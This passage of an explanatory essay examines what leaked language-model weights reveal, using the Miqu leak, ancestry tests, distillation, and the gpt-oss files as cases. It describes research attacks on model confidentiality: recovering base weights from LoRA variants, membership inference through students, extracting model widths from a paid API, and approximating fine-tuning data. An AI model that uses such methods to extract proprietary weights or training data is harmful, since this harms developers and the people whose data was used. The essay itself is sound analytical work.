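Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained the leak in a post that Dataconomy (2024) dates to 31 January. He said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, because it wanted something to offer its first customers quickly. The main training ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked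 model was about four months old. Mensch said the company had made good progress since.

Miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* listing has three files, labelled 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. Their real averages are closer to 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight, because the format also stores the scales and keeps some weights at higher precision. None is a 16-bit version. A commenter in the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution* said that Mistral had given partners only a quantized copy, and that the uploader might have made the smaller files from it. If so, the leaker never had the full-precision weights.

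Outsiders could later check the Llama 2 ancestry from the models' weights alone. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether two models began from the same random weights. Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, which compute intermediate numbers. Their order is arbitrary, because swapping two units, together with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Similar units would therefore share positions only by chance in two models trained from separate random starts, whereas they tend to keep their positions when one model descends from the other. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other and checks whether their positions agree.

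The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and confirmed, despite the rounding, that miqu descends from Llama 2-70B. Mensch had already disclosed this ancestry, but the same test could reveal a model's ancestry when its developer has not disclosed it.

The leaked files were in a format suited to running the model, which most training software could not use. In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, a user called 152334H converted the 5-bit file to 16 bits so that people could train it. When 152334H gave both versions the same prompt, the outputs agreed for most of the first sentence and then diverged. Since the two files held the same rounded numbers, the difference probably came from the software or its settings. The converted model scored 75.5% on MMLU.

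Other users built on the leak almost at once. Featherless' *MiquMaid v1 70B* (2024) dates a fine-tuned version called MiquMaid to 31 January, the day of Mensch's post. The page for 152334H's conversion eventually listed 25 fine-tunes and 50 merges, which are models assembled from the weights of existing ones. For example, wolfram, in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, stacked three overlapping runs of 40 layers from miqu's 80 to make a 120-layer model. Another merge, in Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF*, alternated blocks of miqu's layers with blocks from a different model.

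None of this recovered Mistral's original weights. One commenter urged Mistral to release the model properly, since people had already converted it back to 16 bits several times, and added that "you can train on them". People could indeed train on the converted copies, so the missing digits gave Mistral little practical protection. Wolfram, who also listed the original as unreleased, argued that nobody could restrict the use of the files because copyright does not cover weights produced by a machine. That argument does not address trade-secret protection, which does not depend on copyright.

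Mistral did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the model's page, titled "Might consider attribution", and the uploader accepted it. The edited page, Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, shows the words "Leaked from" above a large logo drawn in text characters. The 2-bit file was still online more than a year later, according to miqudev's listing. Mistral would now struggle to claim that the rounded weights are secret, and Mensch's phrase "quite openly" would not help its case. Under the reasoning in Rockwell, however, losing that claim would not by itself end the company's claim to secrecy for the full-precision weights or its later models.

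Mensch's post did not explain how the watermark worked. A mark that differs for each customer can help a developer trace a leak, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the file, and it may not last. Most methods for marking a model teach it odd answers to a few fixed questions. Fine-tuning or quantization often erases those answers, according to *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. Mensch described the leaked version as quantized and watermarked, so Mistral evidently expected its mark to survive quantization.

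### What a student takes from its teacher

If the customer's employee had leaked a distilled student of Mistral's model, outsiders would have had much less of the original to work with. In the method known as soft distillation, both models read the same text, and at each place the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets of probabilities. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured that gap as

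loss = T² × Σ p_teacher(i) × log( p_teacher(i) / p_student(i) )

where the sum runs over every token *i* in the vocabulary. The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The teacher's weights do not appear in this formula, and its outputs are not enough to determine them. Reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs, so even a student that copied every output perfectly could have come from any of an enormous number of different teachers. Real students are also much smaller than their teachers. Borkar and colleagues used a student with 1.4 billion weights and a teacher with 12 billion, and the teacher's weights cannot be read off the student's. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues class a student with its own random start as independent of its teacher,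 and their test would not link the two.

The formula compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, so both models need the same vocabulary. A student made this way will therefore normally reveal one part of its teacher's design, the tokenizer.

Some small models also contain pieces of a larger one. A developer can *prune* a big model by cutting out layers or hidden units, then train what remains, often by distillation. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B from a pruned copy of Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues traced each layer of the smaller model to its source layer in the larger one. If such a model leaked, it would expose an altered part of the original weights.

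Distillation can also pass information about the teacher's training data to the student. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed this with *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. They trained many practice models, half with the item and half without, and recorded how the two groups' outputs differed. They checked which group the target model resembled. To attack a student, they put each practice model through the whole distillation procedure.

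In one example, the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot that the student had never seen. The attack used only predictions for ten other images, two of which showed birds. It was correct 73% of the time about whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training set, compared with 50% for chance. Most of the ten images showed red objects other than birds. Training on the parrot had led the teacher to rate these objects as slightly bird-like, and the student had learned to do the same.

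On average, the attack worked less well on students than on their teachers, but distillation offered almost no protection for some items. For 5% of items, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on a set of small photographs, less than 5 on shopping records and less than 4 on hospital records. Jagielski and colleagues also point out that an attack on the student can never reveal more than the best attack on the teacher would, because everything a student holds about its teacher's data came through the teacher.

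These models were tiny, and one kind took less than 15 seconds to train, so the researchers could make thousands. An outsider with a leaked language model would have to train many practice teachers of comparable size. The stronger version of the attack also requires the material the developer used for distillation. The experiment shows that information can leak through a student, but it does not give outsiders a practical way to extract it.

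Borkar and colleagues tested for a more direct kind of leak, whether language-model students can reproduce their teacher's training text. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-weight teacher on a million web passages and distilled it into the student using the same passages. They also trained another model of the student's size on those passages without the teacher. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages, the small model trained without it 0.17%, and the student 0.07%. The order was the same in two other model families.

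The student could reproduce only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher could reproduce and the ordinary small model could not. About 96% of what the student memorized was predictable text that both other models had memorized too. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Ordinary training pushes a model to be confident about each exact next token, even in text too complex for it, while distillation lets a small model stay uncertain where it cannot match its teacher.

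A company that distils a rival's model through a paid service often cannot see the model's probabilities, so it trains its student on the teacher's written answers. In the same experiment, a student trained on written answers memorized the same share of passages overall as one trained on probabilities, but it inherited 50 of the passages peculiar to the teacher, about 2.7 times as many.

Other results mostly agree. *From Teacher to Student* (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with three forms of distillation, and Borkar and colleagues cite it as further evidence that distillation can reduce memorization. They also cite a 2025 study of machine translation by Dankers and Raunak, which found that students typically do inherit what their teachers memorized, so the result may depend on the task. The student in the main experiment was trained on the same passages as its teacher. A student distilled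 on different text should reproduce even fewer of the teacher's secret passages.

### Recovering a base model from its variants

Fine-tuned variants can expose more than students do, because they start from the base model's own weights. The risk is greatest with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune cheaply. The developer freezes each table of weights W and trains only a small correction, written as the product of two thin tables B and A. The finished variant is

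W′ = W + BA

For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts nearly 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains only about 131,000. Here, 16 is the *rank* of the correction. A low rank means the correction consists of a few simple patterns spread across the table.

The developer often adds the correction into the weights and distributes only W′. From one such variant, nobody can tell which part is W, because any low-rank correction would fit. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several variants of one base can settle the question, since they share W but each has a different correction. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, treats each table separately:

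1. It averages the variants to get a first guess at the base.
2. It subtracts the guess from each variant and keeps only the strongest patterns in the difference, up to the rank of the correction. These are its estimate of what fine-tuning added.
3. It subtracts each estimated correction from its variant and averages the results, which gives a better guess at the base.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the guess settles.

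An attacker does not need to know the ranks beforehand. The rank of the difference between two variants is at most the sum of the ranks of their corrections, and the researchers combined these limits across many pairs to find the right ranks in every test. An attacker can also use these differences to detect a variant from another base, because its difference from the rest will not be low-rank. The method needs no training data and never runs the model. On a cluster of desktop graphics cards, it can recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

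Horwitz and colleagues report squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Taking square roots gives the typical error in a single weight:

| Base model | Variants used | Typical gap between one variant and the base | Typical error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, which classifies images | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion, which generates images | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
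| Mistral-7B, with variants from supervised fine-tuning | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, with variants from preference optimization | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

By comparison, the 4-bit rounding example allowed an error of up to 10⁻² in each weight. The recoveries are so close that the result is, for practical purposes, the base model, and the recovered Mistral gave answers very similar to the original's. Members of the public had posted the Stable Diffusion variants on a sharing site, so the method does not depend on variants made for the laboratory. However, the figures average the logarithms of the errors across layers, so they can look excellent even if a few layers are recovered badly.

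The method needed eight of the preference-optimized variants of Mistral to recover a model that behaved like the base, so a leak of one variant would not be enough unless the attacker also got the separate file containing that variant's correction. Subtracting the correction, BA, from the variant's weights, W′, gives the base weights directly. The correction file alone contains none of the base weights.

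The method would probably work less well on quantized variants. Horwitz and colleagues worked with variants whose changes to the base weights were low-rank, as LoRA guarantees, meaning that they formed a few simple patterns. Rounding adds a small error to every weight, and those errors have no such structure, so the method could not separate them cleanly from the base.

In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several LoRA versions of one major model. Today, such versions are more likely to come from a company that fine-tunes a closed model for many customers. An intruder who copied a dozen customers' versions might be able to calculate the base model, even if the developer had never put it on the same servers. The developer would then depend on the security of each customer's files, as well as its own security, to keep the base model secret.

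The method does not work on fully fine-tuned models, because full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. Horwitz and colleagues say this is probably the hardest case and leave it for future work. Showing that two such models are related is much easier. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through further training on what Zhu and colleagues put at 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used to train Llama 2. Their test still detected the connection. If two fully fine-tuned variants of a secret base model leaked, an outsider could therefore show that they had a common ancestor without being able to calculate its weights.

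## What the file shows about architecture and training methods

Anyone with a working copy of a model can read most of its architecture from the file, because a computer needs that information to run the model. A file made for running the model does not record how its developer trained it. An outsider has to infer the training methods from the weights, and researchers have mostly tested that kind of inference on tiny image networks.

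In August 2025, OpenAI released the files for two gpt-oss models for anyone to download, one with 117 billion weights and one with 21 billion. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture in detail but has only a few general lines on training.

### Reading the dimensions from the arrays

A weight file is a collection of named *arrays*, which are tables of numbers. Ordinary software can list each array's name and shape (its number of rows and columns) without running the model, and someone who knows how transformers work can work out much of the model's design from that list.

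The *embedding table* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number the model uses to represent a place in the text. In the larger gpt-oss model, the table is 201,088 by 2,880, so the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and the width is 2,880. The file also has a set of arrays for each layer, and counting the sets gives a depth of 36 layers. Each layer also has a *router*, a small table that scores the experts for each token. It has 128 rows, one per expert.

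The number of attention heads takes slightly more work to find. A head compares a *query* from one place in the text with *keys* from other places, and collects *values* from those that match. The query table turns 2,880 numbers into 4,096, which could mean 64 heads using 64 numbers each or 32 heads using 128. In gpt-oss, every layer also stores one extra learned number per head, and there are 64 of these, so the model has 64 heads using 64 numbers each. The key and value tables each produce 512 numbers, enough for eight heads of 64, so groups of eight query heads must share one set of keys and values.

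These dimensions are enough to reproduce the model's total size:

| Part of gpt-oss-120b | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token tables, one for input and one for output | 2 × 201,088 × 2,880 | 1.16 billion |
| Attention (query, key, value and output tables) | 36 × 2,880 × (4,096 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) | 0.96 billion |
| Experts, with three tables each | 36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 | 114.66 billion |
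| Routers, and constants added inside the experts | 36 × 128 × 4 × 2,880 | 0.05 billion |
| Total | | 116.83 billion |

The total matches OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's description omits one number in the calculation, the experts' internal width, but anyone with the file can read it from the shape of the expert tables. A reader without the file can estimate it by dividing the 114.71 billion weights that OpenAI lists for this part of the model by 36 × 128 × 3 × 2,880. The result is about 2,881, which points to a width of 2,880.

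The number of rows in the embedding table can be slightly larger than the vocabulary size. The Pythia models all use the same tokenizer, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists 50,304 rows for two of them and 50,432 for a larger one. The extra rows are padding, which developers add because models run faster with some table sizes.

Quantization rounds a model's weights but doesn't change its architecture, so a quantized copy reveals the architecture as fully as the original. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss with the expert weights quantized to an average of 4.25 bits each. Those weights take up about 61 gigabytes, and the other 2.1 billion weights, at 16 bits each, add about 4. The total of about 65 gigabytes agrees with the published file size.

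### Design choices outside the arrays

Some parts of a design don't affect the shape of any array. The larger gpt-oss model sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts, but the same arrays would fit a model that used 2 or 8. The shapes also don't show that the model's layers alternate between attending to the whole text and attending to a window of 128 tokens, or that its experts use a mathematical function OpenAI calls "unconventional".

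Developers normally record such choices in a short settings file or in the program that runs the model. A leaked model is usable straight away only if it comes with this information or follows a design that existing software already supports. If the information is missing, an outsider can try the likely options and keep whichever makes the model predict ordinary text best. This would be quick for the number of experts and much slower for an unusual function.

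The tokenizer may also reveal something about post-training. OpenAI added tokens to the gpt-oss vocabulary to mark who wrote each message and to separate the model's reasoning from its final answer. Someone who found similar markers in a leaked tokenizer would learn the format of the developer's training conversations, but not their content.

Outsiders have also recovered a model's width without having its file. The width is the length of the list of numbers that a language model, in its last step, multiplies by a large table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model like gpt-oss, with a width of 2,880, produces about 200,000 scores at a time, but they can vary in only 2,880 independent ways. An outsider who collects more than 2,880 sets of scores can find the width by counting the independent patterns.

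In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted architectural details from models offered as paid services. For under $20, they found the widths of two older OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), and recovered an equivalent form of each model's final weight matrix. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then in wide use, but did not publish it. The attack worked because customers could adjust the scores of chosen tokens and see the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The method did not reveal the number of layers or the weights inside them, so a leaked file still discloses far more.

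### Settings saved with an unfinished model

OpenAI released much less information about how it trained gpt-oss:

| Part of the recipe | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Content | A focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge, up to June 2024 |
| Filtering | Filters for hazardous material, reused from GPT-4o |
| Reinforcement learning | Techniques similar to those for its o3 model, with problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields |
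| Computing | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors for the larger model |
| Optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and batch size | Nothing |

The settings in the last row control the training program. The *optimizer* is the rule for adjusting the weights based on measured errors. The *learning rate* sets how large each adjustment is, and developers usually raise it at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, which helps keep training stable. The *batch size* is the amount of text the program processes between adjustments.

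A finished model runs without any of these, so its file normally omits them. An unfinished model's file is more likely to include them, because a team that wants to resume training after an interruption has to restore the optimizer as well as the weights. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued training Pythia and OLMo 2 models with learning rates loaded from optimizer checkpoints that the developers had released. File names can also reveal training details. Those of the OLMo 2 checkpoints listed in *Learning to Read Out* include the training stage, the step number and the number of tokens processed so far. Dividing the tokens by the steps gives the average batch size.

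How much a leak reveals about training depends partly on where the file came from. An intruder who copies a training server may find the exact training settings, but the customer's employee who leaked miqu had only a version made for running the model.

### Guessing settings from finished weights

Finished weights carry some traces of how a developer produced them. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small networks to recognise images, choosing each network's settings at random. The options included five image collections, three optimizers, four batch sizes and four *initializations* (methods of choosing the starting weights). Each network had about 20,000 to 390,000 weights.

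The researchers then trained a second kind of network, called a *meta-classifier*, to predict the settings from a trained network's weights. In the main experiment, every image network had the same architecture and 92,868 weights. After discarding those that had failed to learn, the researchers trained the meta-classifiers on 1,758 networks and tested them on 880 others. The meta-classifiers identified the image collection, the optimizer and the initialization with what the researchers call "fairly high accuracy". They also did well on the activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its inputs) and on whether the training images had been randomly altered. Batch size was the only one of the six settings they failed to identify.

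A much simpler classifier, using only averages and other summary statistics for each layer, was nearly as accurate as the meta-classifier at identifying the image collection, optimizer and activation function. Traces of the optimizer were mainly in the constants that the image-processing layers add to their results. Traces of the image collection were clearest in the first layer, which detects edges. A meta-classifier that saw just 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, could still extract a good deal of information, so even a fragment of a file may be informative.

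*Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) reports similar experiments on four public collections of image networks, each network with 4,970 weights. The best methods identified the initialization 91% to 96% of the time, the activation function 87% to 90% and the optimizer 73% to 80%. Results were weaker for settings that can take any value in a range, with predictions accounting for only 37% to 49% of the variation in learning rate and 20% to 28% of the variation in a setting similar to weight decay.

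Even those results overstate the method's accuracy, because all the networks in these collections used the same random seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. When Schürholt and colleagues built a collection of 100-weight networks using a hundred different seeds, their best guess of the initialization, out of six options, was right 47% of the time. Outsiders normally don't know a commercial developer's seed, so this harder test is closer to a real leak.

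No comparable test on a large language model is known. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main collections of trained models that researchers use for this work, and none contains a large language model. The closest substitute is a collection introduced in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024). It contains 63,796 checkpoints of a small transformer that sorts news articles by topic, with the settings for each. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) used that collection to predict how well the models perform, not how they were trained.

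The newest methods are more accurate but still concern images. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted which classes of pictures had been used to fine-tune a model, with an accuracy of 79% to 97% depending on the architecture. They first subtracted the weights that many variants of one base model had in common. An outsider would therefore need a family of related models with known histories, and would learn about the fine-tuning data, not the original developer's settings.

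Computing time is probably the main obstacle to a direct test. A meta-classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of models with known settings, and training a thousand models like gpt-oss-120b would take about 2.1 billion processor-hours. An outsider could train small models instead and hope that the same patterns appear in large ones, but Schürholt and colleagues got discouraging results even for a smaller leap, from one image collection to another. They tried to rank networks by how much worse each did on new images than on its training images. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.35 to 0.56 when the test networks had learned the same image collection as the practice networks, and between 0.39 and slightly below zero when the collections differed.

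There is some direct evidence that the choice of optimizer has a recognisable effect on a language model's weights. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, whose strengths are called *singular values*. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) compares two versions of a Llama model with 500 million weights, one trained with the AdamW optimizer and the other with a newer one, Muon. The singular values of their attention tables had visibly different distributions. However, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that AdamW concentrated the weights into fewer patterns in a small language model but not in an image model. The effect depends on the task as well as the optimizer, so an analyst would need reference models trained for a similar task to recognise it.

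### Different recipes with similar results

Better classifiers would not entirely solve the problem, because different recipes can lead to similar weights. Eilertsen and colleagues point out that two networks trained in the same way can also differ more, when their weights are compared one by one, than two trained in different ways. This is partly because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary.

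Weight decay shows how two settings can become impossible to separate. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, studied how large the weights of a language model become when training uses Muon. The adjustments tend to make the weights larger and the decay makes them smaller, so the typical size of a weight drifts towards a balance:

size ≈ (0.1 / decay) × (*a* + √(*a*² + 2 × decay × learning rate))

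Here *a* measures how strongly the adjustments push the weights further in the direction they already have. If *a* were zero, the formula would reduce to

size ≈ 0.1 × √(2 × learning rate / decay)

and only the ratio of the two settings would matter. A learning rate of 0.001 with a decay of 0.1 would give a typical weight of about 0.014, and so would a rate of 0.002 with a decay of 0.2. In Apte's experiments *a* was not zero and changed during training, which adds another unknown. The real weights also stopped following the formula near the end of training, and the end is all that a finished file shows.

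A leaked series of checkpoints from one run could expose a training setting that no single file would. In Apte's analysis, the speed at which the weights approach the balance depends on the product of the learning rate and the decay, while their size in the simplified formula depends on the ratio of the two. An outsider who measured both speed and size could in principle work out each setting separately.

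The training settings matter to people trying to recover other secrets. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) presents a method for finding text that would work as well as a model's original fine-tuning data. The method assumes that the optimizer, the number of steps and the starting weights are known. That is reasonable for an open model with a published base, but someone with a leaked file from a closed developer might not know any of them.

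### Work that leaves little or no trace

Teams compare designs by running *ablations*, experiments that change one part of the recipe and hold the rest constant. The losing versions never become part of the final weights, as with Steerling-8B's rejected data mixtures. Someone who finds that gpt-oss has 128 experts per layer cannot tell whether OpenAI tried 64 or 256, or what happened if it did. Abandoned runs leave even less evidence, because a team that returns to an earlier checkpoint after a failure discards the later weights.

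Reinforcement learning also depends on things outside the model. Some developers train a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers, and don't need it once training ends. Others use *training environments*, programs that set the model a task, let it act and check the result. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to use a web browser and run Python code. Anyone who runs the model can see those skills, but not how many tasks OpenAI used, how it scored them or which shortcuts it had to stop the model from taking.

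The computing system used for training is even harder to infer from the file. OpenAI mentions optimizing its code for H100 processors, which would have made training faster. Slower code that performed the same calculations would have produced essentially the same weights, so the file contains almost no information about the optimization.

### Attempts to rebuild an open model's training

Efforts to reproduce open-weight models show what people still lack when they have the complete, full-precision file. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It published the weights and a paper outlining the method, but not the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to fill in the missing parts. Its first questions were how DeepSeek had assembled its reasoning data, which training settings worked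 best, and how much computing and data the process needed.

The project first reproduced the smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. By May 2025 Hugging Face had collected about 350,000 checked reasoning examples from R1 and used them to train a model with 7 billion weights, which performed about as well as DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. This step required only R1's answers. Reproducing the reinforcement learning used to make R1 itself was a separate step, which required Hugging Face to write training code and assemble its own problems.

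The Open-R1 team had DeepSeek's own outline of its method, which someone with a leaked file would usually lack. The team still had to rebuild so much that its work is good evidence that R1's weights did not supply the recipe. It is weaker evidence about what a determined analyst could extract, because the team was trying to produce a working substitute, not to discover DeepSeek's exact settings. A working substitute may be enough for a competitor, and Hugging Face used distillation to reproduce some of R1's abilities while DeepSeek's data and code stayed private.

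Researchers who want exact training settings usually look for them in documents. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) draws on published recipes to reconstruct the learning rates that other developers used throughout their training runs, and takes the batch sizes and weight decay from the developers' documentation.

### Settings that are already public

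That documentation is now extensive, which weakens any claim that a training recipe is secret from beginning to end. Apte compares three large open models whose developers published their main settings:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training text | Highest learning rate | Final learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 22 trillion tokens | 0.00025 | 0.000025 | 0.1 |
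| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion tokens | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 32 trillion tokens | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |

All three developers used Muon for most of the weights, set weight decay to 0.1 and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. A closed developer that did the same would struggle to claim those choices as trade secrets. They resemble the absorbable stitches in the Federal Circuit's implant case, which any competent surgeon would have chosen. OpenAI has not said which optimizer it used for gpt-oss, but if it made the usual choice, not disclosing it does not make it a trade secret.

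Developers' convergence on similar settings also makes it harder to tell whether someone read a setting from a file or guessed it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises this problem for language models that try to identify the dataset another network learned from. A correct answer may come from familiarity with popular public datasets rather than from the weights. Similarly, an analyst who guesses that a leaked model used a weight decay of 0.1 will often be right without opening the file. That guess would not prove that the leak exposed the developer's recipe, and a rival could cite it as evidence that the setting was never secret.

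Developers don't all use the same training settings. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) gives the full recipe for a set of reference models, with a weight decay of 0.05 and a learning rate that stays constant until the last fifth of training. It also reports the trial runs behind those choices. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a weight decay of 0.5 usually beat 0.1 in shorter runs but did worse in the longest. Published comparisons like these also make some knowledge about failures public. They show that the best value depends on the model and the length of the run, so the exact settings a developer found for one large model could still be a secret.

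The method Apte tested shows how a secret of this kind might be lost. It reduces the weight decay as the learning rate falls, a change of only a few lines of code. In Apte's largest experiment, a model with 932 million weights reached the same accuracy at predicting text in about 30% fewer training steps. The method would have been valuable to a developer that discovered it first and kept it secret. Someone examining the weights might have suspected its use, since they ended up about 5.4 times as large as in the standard model, though other settings also affect their size. But the researcher Aaron Defazio published the same rule in 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab has since described using a similar one for its Inkling model. Once the basic rule was public, nobody could claim it as a trade secret, even if no model file had ever leaked.

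## What the weights show about the training data

A model is far too small to contain all the text it learned from. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 70 billion weights hold about 31.5 gigabytes. A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes of text per token, is about 60 terabytes, or 1,900 times as much. Nobody can recover the whole corpus from a leaked file, but an outsider can still look for particular passages, estimate the shares of different kinds of text, or find other data that works nearly as well as the original.

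### How much text a model can hold

Morris and colleagues treat a text as memorized to the extent that having the model lets someone write the text down in fewer bits. Ordinary text would blur the measurement, because a model that can do arithmetic can complete a sum it has never seen. They therefore trained models on random tokens, where only memory helps. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704. The measure is then

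memorized bits = bits in the random data − bits needed to write the data with the model's help

The researchers gave each model larger and larger datasets until the number of bits it stored stopped growing. For example, a model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits (some 36,000 sequences), or 3.65 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

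The models in this experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million weights, so applying the result to a model with 70 billion means extrapolating by a factor of at least 3,500. Morris and colleagues also call their figure a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Other methods give lower figures. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li suggested about 2 bits per weight, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for models that memorized random labels.

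Whichever figure is right, the weights cannot contain the whole corpus. A 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, less than a quarter of one percent of 60 terabytes. Text compresses well, but even a corpus compressed to a tenth of its size would be far too big to fit.

With real web text, the models memorized small datasets passage by passage. As the datasets grew, the models retained less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. On the largest datasets, they completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen. It also became harder to tell whether a passage had been in the training data, which is called membership inference. Morris and colleagues predict that a standard membership test will do no better than chance on an average passage once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. The 70-billion-weight example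 trained on about 214 tokens per weight. The researchers checked their formula on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. For the largest model, the formula predicted test scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96.

These are averages over text that the researchers had carefully deduplicated. Larger models do retain some passages word for word, as Sasi's experiments with Pythia showed, so a leaked model could expose one document while the rest of the corpus stayed secret.

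Fine-tuning data is more exposed because there is much less of it. The main training data for OLMo 2 takes up 22.4 terabytes, while its first post-training stage used 939,000 examples with about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 5 gigabytes. By the estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, the 13-billion-weight version could hold nearly 6 gigabytes, although that includes everything else it has memorized. Developers often select or write fine-tuning examples for a particular purpose, so they may be worth more per token than ordinary web pages.

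### Finding a substitute for the fine-tuning data

SELECT, the method from *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, requires the base model as well as the fine-tuned one. The outsider also supplies a pool of public text. SELECT searches the pool for texts that would have changed the base model in the same way as the secret data:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every text in the pool, for instance with a news topic.
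2. The program subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the overall change.
3. For each text, it calculates the adjustment that training on that text would make. To save computing, it uses only the model's last layer and compresses each adjustment to 4,096 numbers.
4. It picks texts one at a time so that their adjustments, added together, point as nearly as possible in the direction of the overall change.

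In symbols, the program looks for the set of texts *B* that gives the largest value of

Σ u(x) · (W_tuned − W_base)

where the sum covers every text *x* in *B*, and u(x) is the adjustment from that text. The program repeats the comparison at several points on a straight line between the two sets of weights, because a text's effect changes as training proceeds.

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of each task. SELECT chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained the base model again on those:

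| Task | Accuracy with randomly chosen texts | Accuracy with SELECT | Accuracy with the true data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, sorting news into 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, sorting articles into 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, judging whether film reviews are positive | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed almost two-thirds of the gap on AG News but only about a third on IMDB. Picking the texts that matched best individually, without considering how they combined, did worse than picking at random, probably because those texts were too similar.

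The passages SELECT chose were hardly closer in meaning to the secret data than random ones. For AG News, their distance from the secret data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, replacing the chosen texts with real ones reduced the distance to 0.685. A rival using SELECT would therefore get a working substitute for the developer's examples without learning what they were.

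The result changes if the developer's data is already public. The larger the share of true examples the researchers mixed into the pool, the more the chosen texts resembled the original data. A developer that built its dataset from public collections might therefore be unable to keep secret which texts it chose.

The pool also has to suit the task. Accuracy on AG News fell to 36.3% when the pool consisted of film reviews. Knowing the developer's optimizer mattered less. SELECT beat random choice for every combination of three optimizers in the original and repeated training. It did somewhat worse when the original training used AdamW, perhaps because weight decay removes some of the signal.

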